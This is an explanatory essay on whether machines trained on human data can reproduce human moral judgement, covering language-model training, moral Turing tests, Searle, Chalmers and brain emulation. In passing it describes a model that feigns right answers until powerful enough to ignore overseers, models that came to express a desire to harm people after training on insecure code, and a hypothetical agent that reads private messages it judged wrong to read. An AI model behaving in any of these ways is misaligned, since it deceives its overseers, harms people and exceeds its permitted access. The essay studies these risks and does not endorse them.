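# Whether an artificial learner trained on human data can reproduce human moral judgement

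## Three ways a machine could come to judge as people do

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a person or an outcome is right, wrong, permissible, good or bad, together with whatever produces it. People make such judgements all day, mostly without effort, and they largely agree on clear cases. Computer programs now produce the same kind of verdict. Anyone can describe a quarrel with a landlord to a chatbot, ask who is in the wrong, and get an answer that a sensible friend might give. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a program judges as people do, and whether engineers could ever build one that does.

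Much of the disagreement goes back to a thought experiment. Suppose someone scanned a human brain in complete detail and ran the copy on a computer. If the copy were good enough, it would remember what the person remembers and condemn what she condemns, so human moral judgement would not depend on having a brain made of cells. Nobody can copy a human brain today, but engineers can train a machine on what human brains have produced, and perhaps that machine would also end up with human morals.

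*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them), takes roughly this route. It treats a sped-up copy of someone's brain as an "existence proof" that a more intelligent agent can share the aims of a less intelligent one, then proposes a program that would learn a person's mind bit by bit from her behaviour. Its author does not think that what holds for the copy automatically holds for the program, and suspects that imitation by very large neural networks is unsafe by default.

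Others reject outright the step from copying a brain to training a machine. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that children respond to moral teaching as they do because of how human brains work, and that the same teaching would affect a machine of another design differently. One can reject this step and still accept the thought experiment about copying. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes research on copying brains, grants that a copied human would be an aligned or mostly aligned AI "in a sense". The dispute is mainly about how much of the copy's moral judgement a trained machine would have.

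### Verdict, grounds and motive

Whether a machine judges as people do depends on whether one means the verdict or its grounds. The verdict is the answer alone, such as "wrong". The grounds are the features of the case on which the verdict depends. Suppose Ana and Ben both say it is wrong to keep the cash from a wallet found on a train, Ana because the owner will go short and Ben because the money belongs to somebody else. If they learn that the owner is a millionaire who will never notice, Ana may change her verdict while Ben does not. The difference in their grounds shows only when the case changes.

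A person can also reach the verdict on ordinary grounds and still keep the cash, so the motive to act on a judgement is separate from the judgement. The essayist Scott Alexander made this distinction central to a chatroom conversation with Yudkowsky. In their example, parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Most children acquire at least some real aversion to theft, but a few, including sociopaths, learn only to avoid being caught. Both kinds of child may behave alike while someone is watching, and both will tell a teacher that stealing is wrong. Alexander took Yudkowsky to fear that AI training would produce a machine like the sociopath, which would give the right answers until it had enough power to ignore the people who could punish it. He asked why a machine would not internalise the prohibition, as most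 children do. Yudkowsky replied that human children rely on complicated inborn machinery to get from punishment to real aversion, and that nobody should expect AI training to have the same result.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that an AI does not become drunk by imitating a drunk person. The comparison is fair, but it fits some parts of moral judgement better than others. If a program that imitates an accountant correctly totals columns of figures it has never met before, it has really done the addition. Giving moral verdicts is more like adding than like being drunk, because a machine that reliably gives the human verdict on new cases has that ability. Motive is closer to drunkenness, because a machine can produce the sentence "stealing is wrong" without having any aversion to stealing. The grounds for a verdict fall somewhere in between, because an imitator can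 get a long run of verdicts right by relying on features that no person would care about, such as the wording of the question, and then go wrong when those features change.

### Matching people is different from being right

Whether a machine can match human moral judgement is a different question from whether that judgement is correct. An exact emulation of a cruel man would reproduce his cruelty and so be a bad moral adviser. A machine trained on the books and court records of a slaveholding society might accurately learn that society's view of slavery. If it concluded instead that slavery was an abomination, it would be right but would fail to match the society's judgement.

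If the questions are kept apart, people who believe in objective moral facts and people who think morality is a human invention can agree, for the same reasons, on whether a machine gives the same verdicts as humans, because that question is about machines and humans. The two groups will still disagree about how much a match is worth. Someone who thinks human morality is badly flawed may want a machine to improve on it, while someone who thinks there is nothing beyond human morality to get right may see a match as the most anyone could ask.

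Because people disagree with each other, reproducing "human moral judgement" also requires choosing whose judgement to reproduce. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* denies that there are "human values" and considers only the alignment of one agent with one person. That view is extreme, and widely shared verdicts on theft and cruelty count against it, but the choice of whom to reproduce still matters. A copied brain would match one individual, prejudices included. A machine trained on the writing of millions of people has no single person to match, and may reproduce the majority's opinion, the spread of opinions, or a blend that nobody holds.

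### The emulation, the human-like learner and the imitation learner

An emulation, also called an upload, is a program that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the brain. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. It would therefore have the person's brain structure, memories and innate drives, which are the reactions and rewards that a brain has before it learns and that shape what it comes to want. It would lack her body unless someone simulated that too, and its experiences would diverge from hers from the moment of copying.

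A human-like learner is a machine designed to learn the way a human brain does, without copying any particular brain. Alexander described one when he asked Yudkowsky whether an engineer could build a network with the size and structural parameters of a brain, feed it the same training data, and have it learn "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught". Alexander expected the answer to be yes, perhaps even by definition, but Yudkowsky thought it was obviously no.

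They differ partly over how much the word "structure" covers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which builds on work by the researcher Steven Byrnes, divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals, priorities and reward signals for that learning. An engineer who reproduced only the learning part would have a machine that could learn almost anything, with no human influence on what it wanted to learn. So a human-like learner shares the general plan of a brain, but it has human drives only if somebody works out what they are and builds them in. It also needs an upbringing. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, imagines an AI with a loving family and peers to get along with, and argues that for a sufficiently capable system the training data and procedure matter more than the architecture. A commenter on the LessWrong posting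 objected that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. On this view, most children want to play well with others, and that desire comes from their own brains. The rock comparison is unfair to a proposal about capable learners, but the commenter also made the serious point that surroundings train nothing until someone specifies which situations count as rewards.

An imitation learner is a machine of any design, trained to predict or reproduce what people say or do. It doesn't need a brain's structure or drives, it has no childhood, and it learns only from the record of people's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the limits of such a record with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asked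 about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the brain would find the actual memory or report that there was none.

The example is a strong objection to the idea that text could bring back a particular person, but a weaker one to the idea that text could convey morality, because people share much of their morality. Whatever one diarist left out is lost, but other people wrote down much of what she had in common with them. Even if a machine trained on millions of diaries never recovered her childhood, it might still learn a good deal about when people think a promise is binding.

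| | Emulation | Human-like learner | Imitation learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain structure | One person's | The general human plan | Any design |
| Innate drives | That person's | Only those that engineers build in | None built in |
| Experience | A remembered human life | Its own upbringing | None of its own; only other people's accounts |
| Recorded behaviour | Useful for checking the copy | Optional | Its whole human inheritance |
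| State in 2026 | None of a human brain | No complete one | In wide use, with post-training |

Some proposals combine these approaches. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* ("ems" are emulations) recommends training a neural network with a mostly human-like structure on data from brain implants, which would be far richer than text. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* also proposes giving an imitation learner brain measurements, to make a person's actions easier to predict. The more of a brain's inner activity such a machine had to reproduce, the closer it would come to an emulation.

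### How engineers make a language model

The most important imitation learners at present are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Everything the model can do after training depends on the values of these parameters.

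Pretraining largely determines a network's parameters. Engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and at each point compare its prediction with the actual next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network predicts text very well. Developers call the result a base model.

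Predicting the next word is a shallow skill in a small enough model, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why it can demand more. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of how multiplication works, and to continue a story it needs some grasp of the characters. In the paper's example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months. He puts his ambition ahead of their friendship and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue this story, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Human writing is full of small betrayals like this one, often accompanied by readers' judgements, and a model that predicts those judgements has learned something about what people condemn.

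A base model is awkward to talk to because it will continue any text in any voice. Developers can turn it into a rough assistant by giving it a few sample conversations to continue, in which an assistant behaves helpfully. Post-training makes the change lasting. Developers give the model conversations with users and adjust its parameters again, making replies they like more probable and replies they dislike less probable. To do this, they may use examples of good answers, people's ratings, or automatic rewards for solving a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger pretraining runs still help.

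A chatbot's moral verdict therefore has at least two sources, the human text it learned from and its developer's later training. A chatbot that declines to take sides on abortion may be following its developer's wishes, even if the human text was far from neutral. This later training can also affect much more than developers intend. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure computer code then expressed a desire to harm people when discussing topics unrelated to code. The broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by proposing that pretraining teaches a model to portray many kinds of character, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Slipping flaws into someone's program fits a malicious character, whereas writing flawed code on request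 fits a helpful one.

Today's chatbots are therefore imitation learners that post-training has altered, though it is not settled by how much. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, concede that such networks differ greatly from brains and learn very differently, but find the resulting assistants "shockingly human-like". *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own, beyond those of the character it portrays, and whether longer and more intensive post-training will make future systems less like any character from human writing. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes this as "likely a few decades away".

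## What counts as reproducing a moral judgement

A chatbot that calls theft wrong agrees with nearly everybody about theft. Whether it has reproduced human moral judgement depends on how much more than that one asks of it. In rising order of difficulty, one might ask a machine to:

1. give the verdict that most people give;
2. give the same spread of verdicts, so that it splits where people split;
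3. rest its verdicts on the same grounds;
4. give the human verdict on unfamiliar cases, which researchers call out of distribution because they differ from the cases the machine learned from;
5. be as ready as people are to act on its verdicts.

The order suits a machine compared with a whole population. A machine that emulates one person would only have to match that person's verdicts, so the spread of verdicts would matter only where that person wavers.

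### The majority verdict and the spread of verdicts

Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether it was acceptable for a man to refuse to lend his brother money for a wedding, and 70 say it was. The researchers then ask a language model the same question 100 times. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so its answers could vary, but this one answers "acceptable" every time. If the researchers compare only the majority verdicts, they will record a perfect match, even though 30 people thought the man had behaved badly and the model never gave that answer.

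Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, use a measure that picks up the missing 30. For each dilemma they take the share of people who answer "acceptable" and the share of model runs that answer "acceptable", and subtract one from the other, ignoring the sign:

gap = | human share − model share | = | 0.70 − 1.00 | = 0.30

A gap of 0 means the model's runs split between the two verdicts in the same proportions as people do, and a gap of 1 means all the people gave one verdict and all the runs gave the other. Russo and colleagues average the gap over 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They prompt the model once for every human judgement of a dilemma, so both shares are based on the same number of answers.

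A small gap guarantees the same majority only when people are not closely divided. If 55 of 100 people answer "acceptable" and 45 of 100 runs produce that answer, the gap is only 0.10, far smaller than in the case of the brothers, but the majorities disagree. Even a perfect imitator would usually have a gap above 0. The dataset has an average of 32 judgements per dilemma, and two random groups of 32 from a population that splits 70 to 30 would differ by about 0.09 on average by chance.

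Comparing a crowd with a single program is also odd. The 30 people who condemned the man would presumably condemn him again next week. A model that condemned him in 30 runs out of 100 would be contradicting itself, and a person who did the same would seem to be tossing a weighted coin. Russo and colleagues try to address this by asking the model to answer as a person of a given age and gender, and by pooling the answers of several models into a panel. A model could instead reply every time that about 70 per cent of people would side with the man. That answer would show more knowledge of human opinion than a 70–30 split across runs, but the measure can't score it because it isn't a verdict.

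### Verdicts that rest on the same grounds

A model can match the split in people's answers exactly and still respond to the wrong feature of a case. Suppose Dana promised to help a friend move house but went to a concert instead. Of 100 people, 20 say this is acceptable, and 20 of 100 model runs give the same answer. A researcher then changes the wording from "promised" to "told him she would be there". The people split as before, because Dana gave her word either way. But 60 of the 100 model runs now call it acceptable, because the model was responding to the word "promised" rather than to the promise itself.

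Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, cite earlier work in which researchers reversed models' verdicts with this kind of rewording. They argue by analogy with arithmetic that predicting people's verdicts is a different task from reasoning morally. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its success at prediction would not make it competent at mathematics.

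That is a fair point about being right, but a less convincing one about whether the predictor has reproduced how people judge. A machine that predicted people's answers to every possible sum would have to do the arithmetic, as the program that totals an accountant's columns does, and also reproduce people's mistakes. The predictors that worry Kilov and colleagues fall well short of this, since they do well on familiar questions but fail when the wording changes. Arithmetic also has correct answers against which to count human errors, whereas in ethics people often disagree about whether the popular verdict is an error.

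Kilov and colleagues test a model's reasons as well as its verdict. They have it list the relevant features of a case, divide 100 points of weight among them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement and identify what further information would be useful. This tests much more than a verdict alone does, but a model could merely respond to the word "promised" and still write a good explanation about broken trust.

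People's stated reasons are unreliable too. In studies of moral dumbfounding, psychologists describe a taboo but harmless act, and many people condemn it without being able to say what is wrong with it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* applies this method to language models. Better evidence of what a judgement is based on comes from changing the case one feature at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes.

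Researchers mostly test less than this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. Researchers tested verdicts in all but one of the papers, but in only 33 did they ask for justifications, and in 23 they examined whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case.

### Unfamiliar cases, and acting on the verdict

Different grounds for a moral judgement can lead to the same verdicts on ordinary cases but different verdicts on unusual ones. Imagine a model that has learned from thousands of everyday examples that people may use somebody's belongings if the owner agrees. When testers vary the examples in every way they can think of, its verdicts change as people's do. Someone then asks about a company that built a talking replica of a dead woman from her private letters, with permission from her children, who had inherited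 them. Suppose most people think the company has wronged the dead woman, but the model approves because the owners consented. Nobody in the training examples had wronged a dead person, so the testers had no chance to notice that the model had learned a rule about owners, while people cared about something broader.

Another model might give the human verdict on the replica and still not act on its verdicts. Suppose a company deploys it as an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending emails and editing files. The model says that reading a colleague's private messages would be wrong. A manager then tells it to find out why a deal fell through, and it reads a colleague's private messages, which are the quickest way to find out. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and report that a language model's moral understanding does not predict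 its behaviour. Only two of the 69 papers in their survey tested models in interactive scenarios, where they had to respond to a changing situation.

People do not always act on their verdicts either. Someone may condemn fare-dodging and still walk through an open barrier without paying. A machine that always did what it judged right would behave better than the people who built it. Few people would object to this, but strictly speaking the machine would fail to reproduce human moral judgement.

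### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to ethics in 2000. In their moral Turing test, the judge asks only about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell its answers from a person's. Testers do not need to agree on a moral theory first, so a follower of Kant and a follower of Mill could run the test together.

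Allen and his co-authors saw that a judge might identify the machine because its answers were better than a person's. They therefore suggested a comparative version of the test, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. This solves the problem, but the test no longer measures likeness to human judgement, since a machine much wiser than any living person could pass.

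Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as the measure because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning as badly as people sometimes do. They would prefer systems that represent their norms explicitly, so that others can inspect and verify how the systems decide. This is good advice for a system built from written rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose norms, if it has any, are spread across billions of learned parameters.

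Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends the test. In its favour, people also judge one another by words and conduct, though they rely, without noticing, on knowing that the other person has a human brain. When they judge a machine, they have only its words and conduct to go on.

Psychologists have since run versions of the test with real participants. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed nearly 300 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. In one case, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. An undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had generated the other. Before participants knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages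 higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a chatbot had produced one passage in each pair and asked which one, and participants answered correctly significantly more often than chance.

GPT-4 thus passed the comparative version and failed the original, perhaps because its answers were conspicuously good, as Aharoni and colleagues suggest. The standard for comparison was fairly low, though, because even the best student answers, which the researchers selected, were only a few sentences long and written by beginners.

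Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, and collected a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification each time. Some scenarios raised no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or whether to push someone off a bridge to stop it. New participants read a selection of the answers, said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, earning five cents for every correct guess. They were right 64 per cent of the time in the group that saw the older model's answers and 71 per cent in the group that saw the newer model's, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Their earlier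 account of the study, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), also describes a group who identified the machine more often than chance even after the researchers had shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors.

In the results for both models combined, participants agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written, whoever had actually written them. This held for the moral and the non-moral scenarios, although the group that saw the newer model showed no significant difference on personal dilemmas like the one on the bridge. When Garcia and colleagues compared answers by their true source, however, participants agreed more with the machines than with people on those personal dilemmas. Some participants evidently liked a machine's answer and thought a person had written it. Garcia and colleagues call the lower agreement with answers attributed to machines an anti-AI bias,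 and it may well be one, but participants formed their own beliefs about who had written what, so a reader who already disliked an answer may have attributed it to a machine for that reason.

Length, typing errors and the use of "I" all influenced the judges' guesses, and none of them has much to do with ethics. The models are also several generations old. Even if a current model fooled every judge, that would show only that its verdicts and stated reasons look human on the cases tested. The judges could not vary a case to see what the answers depended on, and they never saw anyone act.

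### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a table. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block thought the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

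A moral version of the lookup table would match human verdicts very well. Its verdict on Dana would change if she had never made the promise, but not if the case were only reworded, because the programmers had filled in both entries correctly. The table would already cover every case. With a second table for movements, the machine would also behave decently. If grounds are simply the features on which a verdict depends, this machine shares human grounds, yet hardly anyone would say that it weighs a broken promise, or weighs anything. So a machine that judges as people do seems to need the right sort of internal process as well as the right pattern of answers.

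Nobody could build the table. Even if a moral case consisted of only 300 yes-or-no facts, the table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the table to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies. But the size matters for real machines, because a language model cannot hold a separate answer for every possible case. If it does well on cases that are really new, it must be using regularities that hold across cases rather than looking up stored answers, though these may not be the regularities that people use.

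Testers often can't tell which cases are new to a model. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and her co-authors call this sort of difficulty the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the problem as follows: it is hard to establish whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) interprets this to mean that a model with performance alone might imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

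Joshua May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so testers need questions that the models have never seen and on which the obvious guess is wrong. The paper's own example involves artificial insemination and a confusing family tree. In a case of this kind, one man might secretly father a child with his son's wife, while another donates sperm through a clinic because his son is infertile and the couple have asked him to. In both cases the son brings up his own half-sibling. Only the affair involves a betrayal, so a model that also condemned the donation, as a kind of incest, would be judging by the resemblance between the cases rather than by what makes the affair wrong. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, compares such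 cases to two chess positions that look alike, although a change to one pawn reverses their tactical meaning.

May also wants testers to vary both details that matter and details that do not. For example, a lie to one's spouse is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. The question format should vary too, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

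One question on the Stanford slides is whether people would pass if testers held them to the same standard. They might not, since people answer the trolley and bridge cases differently even though both trade one life for five. A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but show the relevant ability in the probabilities they give to the possible answers. Human participants also often get instructions and practice rounds that models do not. So a single answer, good or bad, does not prove whether a model judges on human grounds. Reversing its answer whenever the format changes is stronger evidence that it does not, unless people change their answers in the same cases.

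### Whether judging requires feeling

Some philosophers think that moral judgement requires feeling, so they deny that the right answers, conduct and internal process would be enough for a machine to make moral judgements. The idea goes back to sentimentalism, the view of David Hume and others that moral judgements come from sentiments such as approval and disgust, and not from reason alone.

The modest form of sentimentalism holds that feelings cause people's moral judgements. Many psychologists accept something like it, and *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* starts from the same premise when it asks what morality a model without emotions could have. The bold form holds that the feeling is part of the judgement itself, so a creature that felt nothing about cruelty could say "cruelty is wrong" but could not judge it to be wrong. Some philosophers describe psychopaths this way.

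Carissa Véliz argues for a version of the bold claim in a 2021 paper on what she calls moral zombies. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no inner experience. A moral zombie would comfort the bereaved and hand in lost wallets without feeling anything. Her argument that it would not be a moral agent is roughly that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" would be items on a list, with numbers for their importance. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so nobody can properly hold it responsible. Véliz thinks all this applies to algorithms, which do some of what moral agents do without any experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*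 argues more conditionally that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Disapproval, for example, arises when someone notices a wrong, competes with her other concerns, and leads her to object or make amends. If a state in a machine did all that, it would be disapproval, whatever the machine was made of. John Searle's objection to brain simulation is largely a rejection of this step. A functionalist may add that the machine would also feel something, because feeling is a matter of function too, or may hold that it could judge without feeling. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind, provided that it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state,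 and can adapt the rules by which its state changes. Functionalists can still deny that Block's machine makes judgements, because it relies on a table and lacks the interacting states they require.

Véliz's premise about pain is open to doubt, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to stab someone. She could answer that they have felt fear and grief and can work out the rest. That seems right, but it concedes that people can understand a kind of suffering they have never had, partly from what others tell them. A language model has taken in more first-hand accounts of pain than any human could read. Véliz would presumably say that these accounts are no use to a reader who has never felt anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns of the opposite error of dismissing a capacity because it does not work in a recognisably human way, which the primatologist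 Frans de Waal named anthropodenial.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Both can accept that an unfeeling machine might match the majority verdict, and even the spread of verdicts, on familiar questions. Someone who holds only that feelings cause human verdicts has reason to expect such a machine to go wrong on unfamiliar cases, where it has no pity or disgust to guide it, and to be slow to act on its verdicts. Experiments can test both predictions.

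The zombie in Véliz's argument by definition gives the same verdicts as a person and behaves accordingly, so she does not expect it to make mistakes. She disputes whether its good conduct would count as acting on a moral judgement and, if having a ground means understanding why it matters, whether it could share human grounds. Functionalists say that a machine that met all five standards by the right sort of process would have everything that judging requires. Further tests of verdicts or behaviour cannot settle this disagreement, because the person and the zombie would get the same score on every test.

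## What copying a human brain would show

Tests of a machine's answers always leave some doubt about what produced them. The thought experiment about copying a brain starts instead with somebody who certainly makes moral judgements. Maria, a retired nurse, thinks her brother was wrong to sell their late mother's piano without asking her. Suppose someone scans Maria's brain and runs the result on a computer. One can argue as follows that the copy would make moral judgements too:

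1. Maria's moral judgement depends on how her brain is organised, at some level of detail.
2. An emulation of her brain preserves that organisation.
3. So the emulation would judge as Maria would in the same circumstances.
4. The emulation is artificial, so some artificial system can make human moral judgements.

The argument is about what is possible in principle, so it does not matter when anyone builds an emulation. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly predicted human-level AI by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be an AI. He set aside the question of whether the emulation would really have a mind by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. A behavioural measure would also work for Maria's verdicts and conduct, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that condemning the sale takes more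 than saying "wrong" and refusing to visit her brother. For them, the claim that organisation is enough needs a separate defence.

### Whether organisation is enough

The best-known attack on that claim is John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his written answers for a native speaker's, although he does not understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

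Some researchers replied that Searle had picked the wrong sort of program. If a program simulated every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, they said, it would surely understand Chinese. Searle answered by imagining a man operating a huge system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the correct Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone suggests that the two together do, he replies that the man could memorise the whole system and do all the firings in his imagination, and would still not understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not the causal powers that produce understanding. On this view, pipes that reproduced Maria's brain would deliver the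 verdict "wrong", but nothing in the system would have condemned her brother.

Searle's argument works better against the programs he first had in mind, which answered questions about simple stories set in restaurants. He observed that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. That describes a restaurant program fairly, but a copied brain would also contain traces of the hamburgers its owner had eaten, connected to the word as they are in her brain. The man turning the valves knows nothing about these traces, but this doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding, since Maria knows about pianos even though no single neuron of hers does.

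Searle thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that one with a different chemistry might. He denied only that a machine could understand merely by running the right program. So he could agree that an artificial system might make human moral judgements, provided it duplicated the brain's causal powers.

Chalmers argues that the right organisation is enough even for consciousness. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience, he imagined silicon chips gradually replacing a person's neurons, and he returned to the idea in 2010. In Maria's case, a tiny device would attach itself to one neuron, learn how it responds to signals, and take over its work. More devices would do the same until she had no neurons left. Each would send the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so Maria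 would go on complaining about the piano exactly as she would have with her original neurons.

If Maria is no longer conscious at the end, her consciousness either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a whole inner life could depend on one neuron, or on one small part of a neuron. He finds fading almost as hard to believe. Halfway through, Maria might see only in black and white while sincerely describing the green curtains. Her mind would be working normally, yet she would be badly wrong about her own experience. He concludes that she stays conscious throughout. On his view, a simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

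Chalmers uses a related argument to show that the copy's experiences would be of the same kind as Maria's. If silicon made red things look blue, switching between a piece of her brain and its silicon duplicate would make the colours flip back and forth without her noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, answers that introspection could well miss a real change like this. He seems right that Maria's failure to notice would prove little, because the duplicate would keep every process she could use to notice a change working as before. A commenter on his post defended Chalmers by saying that he had only called such a change very strange, not logically impossible. The argument is therefore about plausibility. It also helps Chalmers that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and he sees no difference in principle that would let neurons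 do it but not silicon.

The same reasoning applies to moral judgement. If the all-silicon Maria only produces the word "wrong" and condemns nothing, then either a single replacement ended her condemnation, or she condemned her brother less and less while arguing as fiercely as ever. Both are hard to believe. Someone who thinks that judging requires feeling still needs Chalmers's conclusion about consciousness to accept that the silicon Maria judges. For a functionalist, it is enough that her brain's organisation is preserved.

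Even if Chalmers is right, it might be impossible to organise silicon in the necessary way. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to be organised as required. Whether a computer could be organised this way depends on how much of the brain's detail matters.

### How much of the brain an emulation must copy

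Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took up this question in a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They describe eleven levels of detail, the last of which covers quantum interactions within and between molecules. The levels in the middle matter most:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | Average activity and connections |
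| 4. Spiking network | Also when neurons fire and how their synapses change |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within cells |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected the first emulations would also need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which include the arrangement of proteins inside cells.

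A middle level of detail is enough only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a model can get the larger events right without following every smaller one. Computers have it, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by tracking the bits in its memory and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies alter large ones. Nobody has established whether the brain has scale separation, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence a decision about a sensation. If no middle level were enough, engineers might have to copy the brain atom by atom. If they had to build a physical duplicate, the argument would show only that a manufactured brain can make moral judgements, which Searle could accept.

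Even a successful emulation might sometimes disagree with the original. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation of an individual as a success if its activity resembles hers more than anyone else's and it keeps most of her memories and skills. A copy of Maria could meet that standard and still think that selling the piano was fine, so the argument needs a closer copy. But it can't require identical behaviour, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Maria has made up her mind about the sale, so that range should contain only one verdict on it. But on a given morning, Maria and the copy might each decide either way about forgiving her brother.

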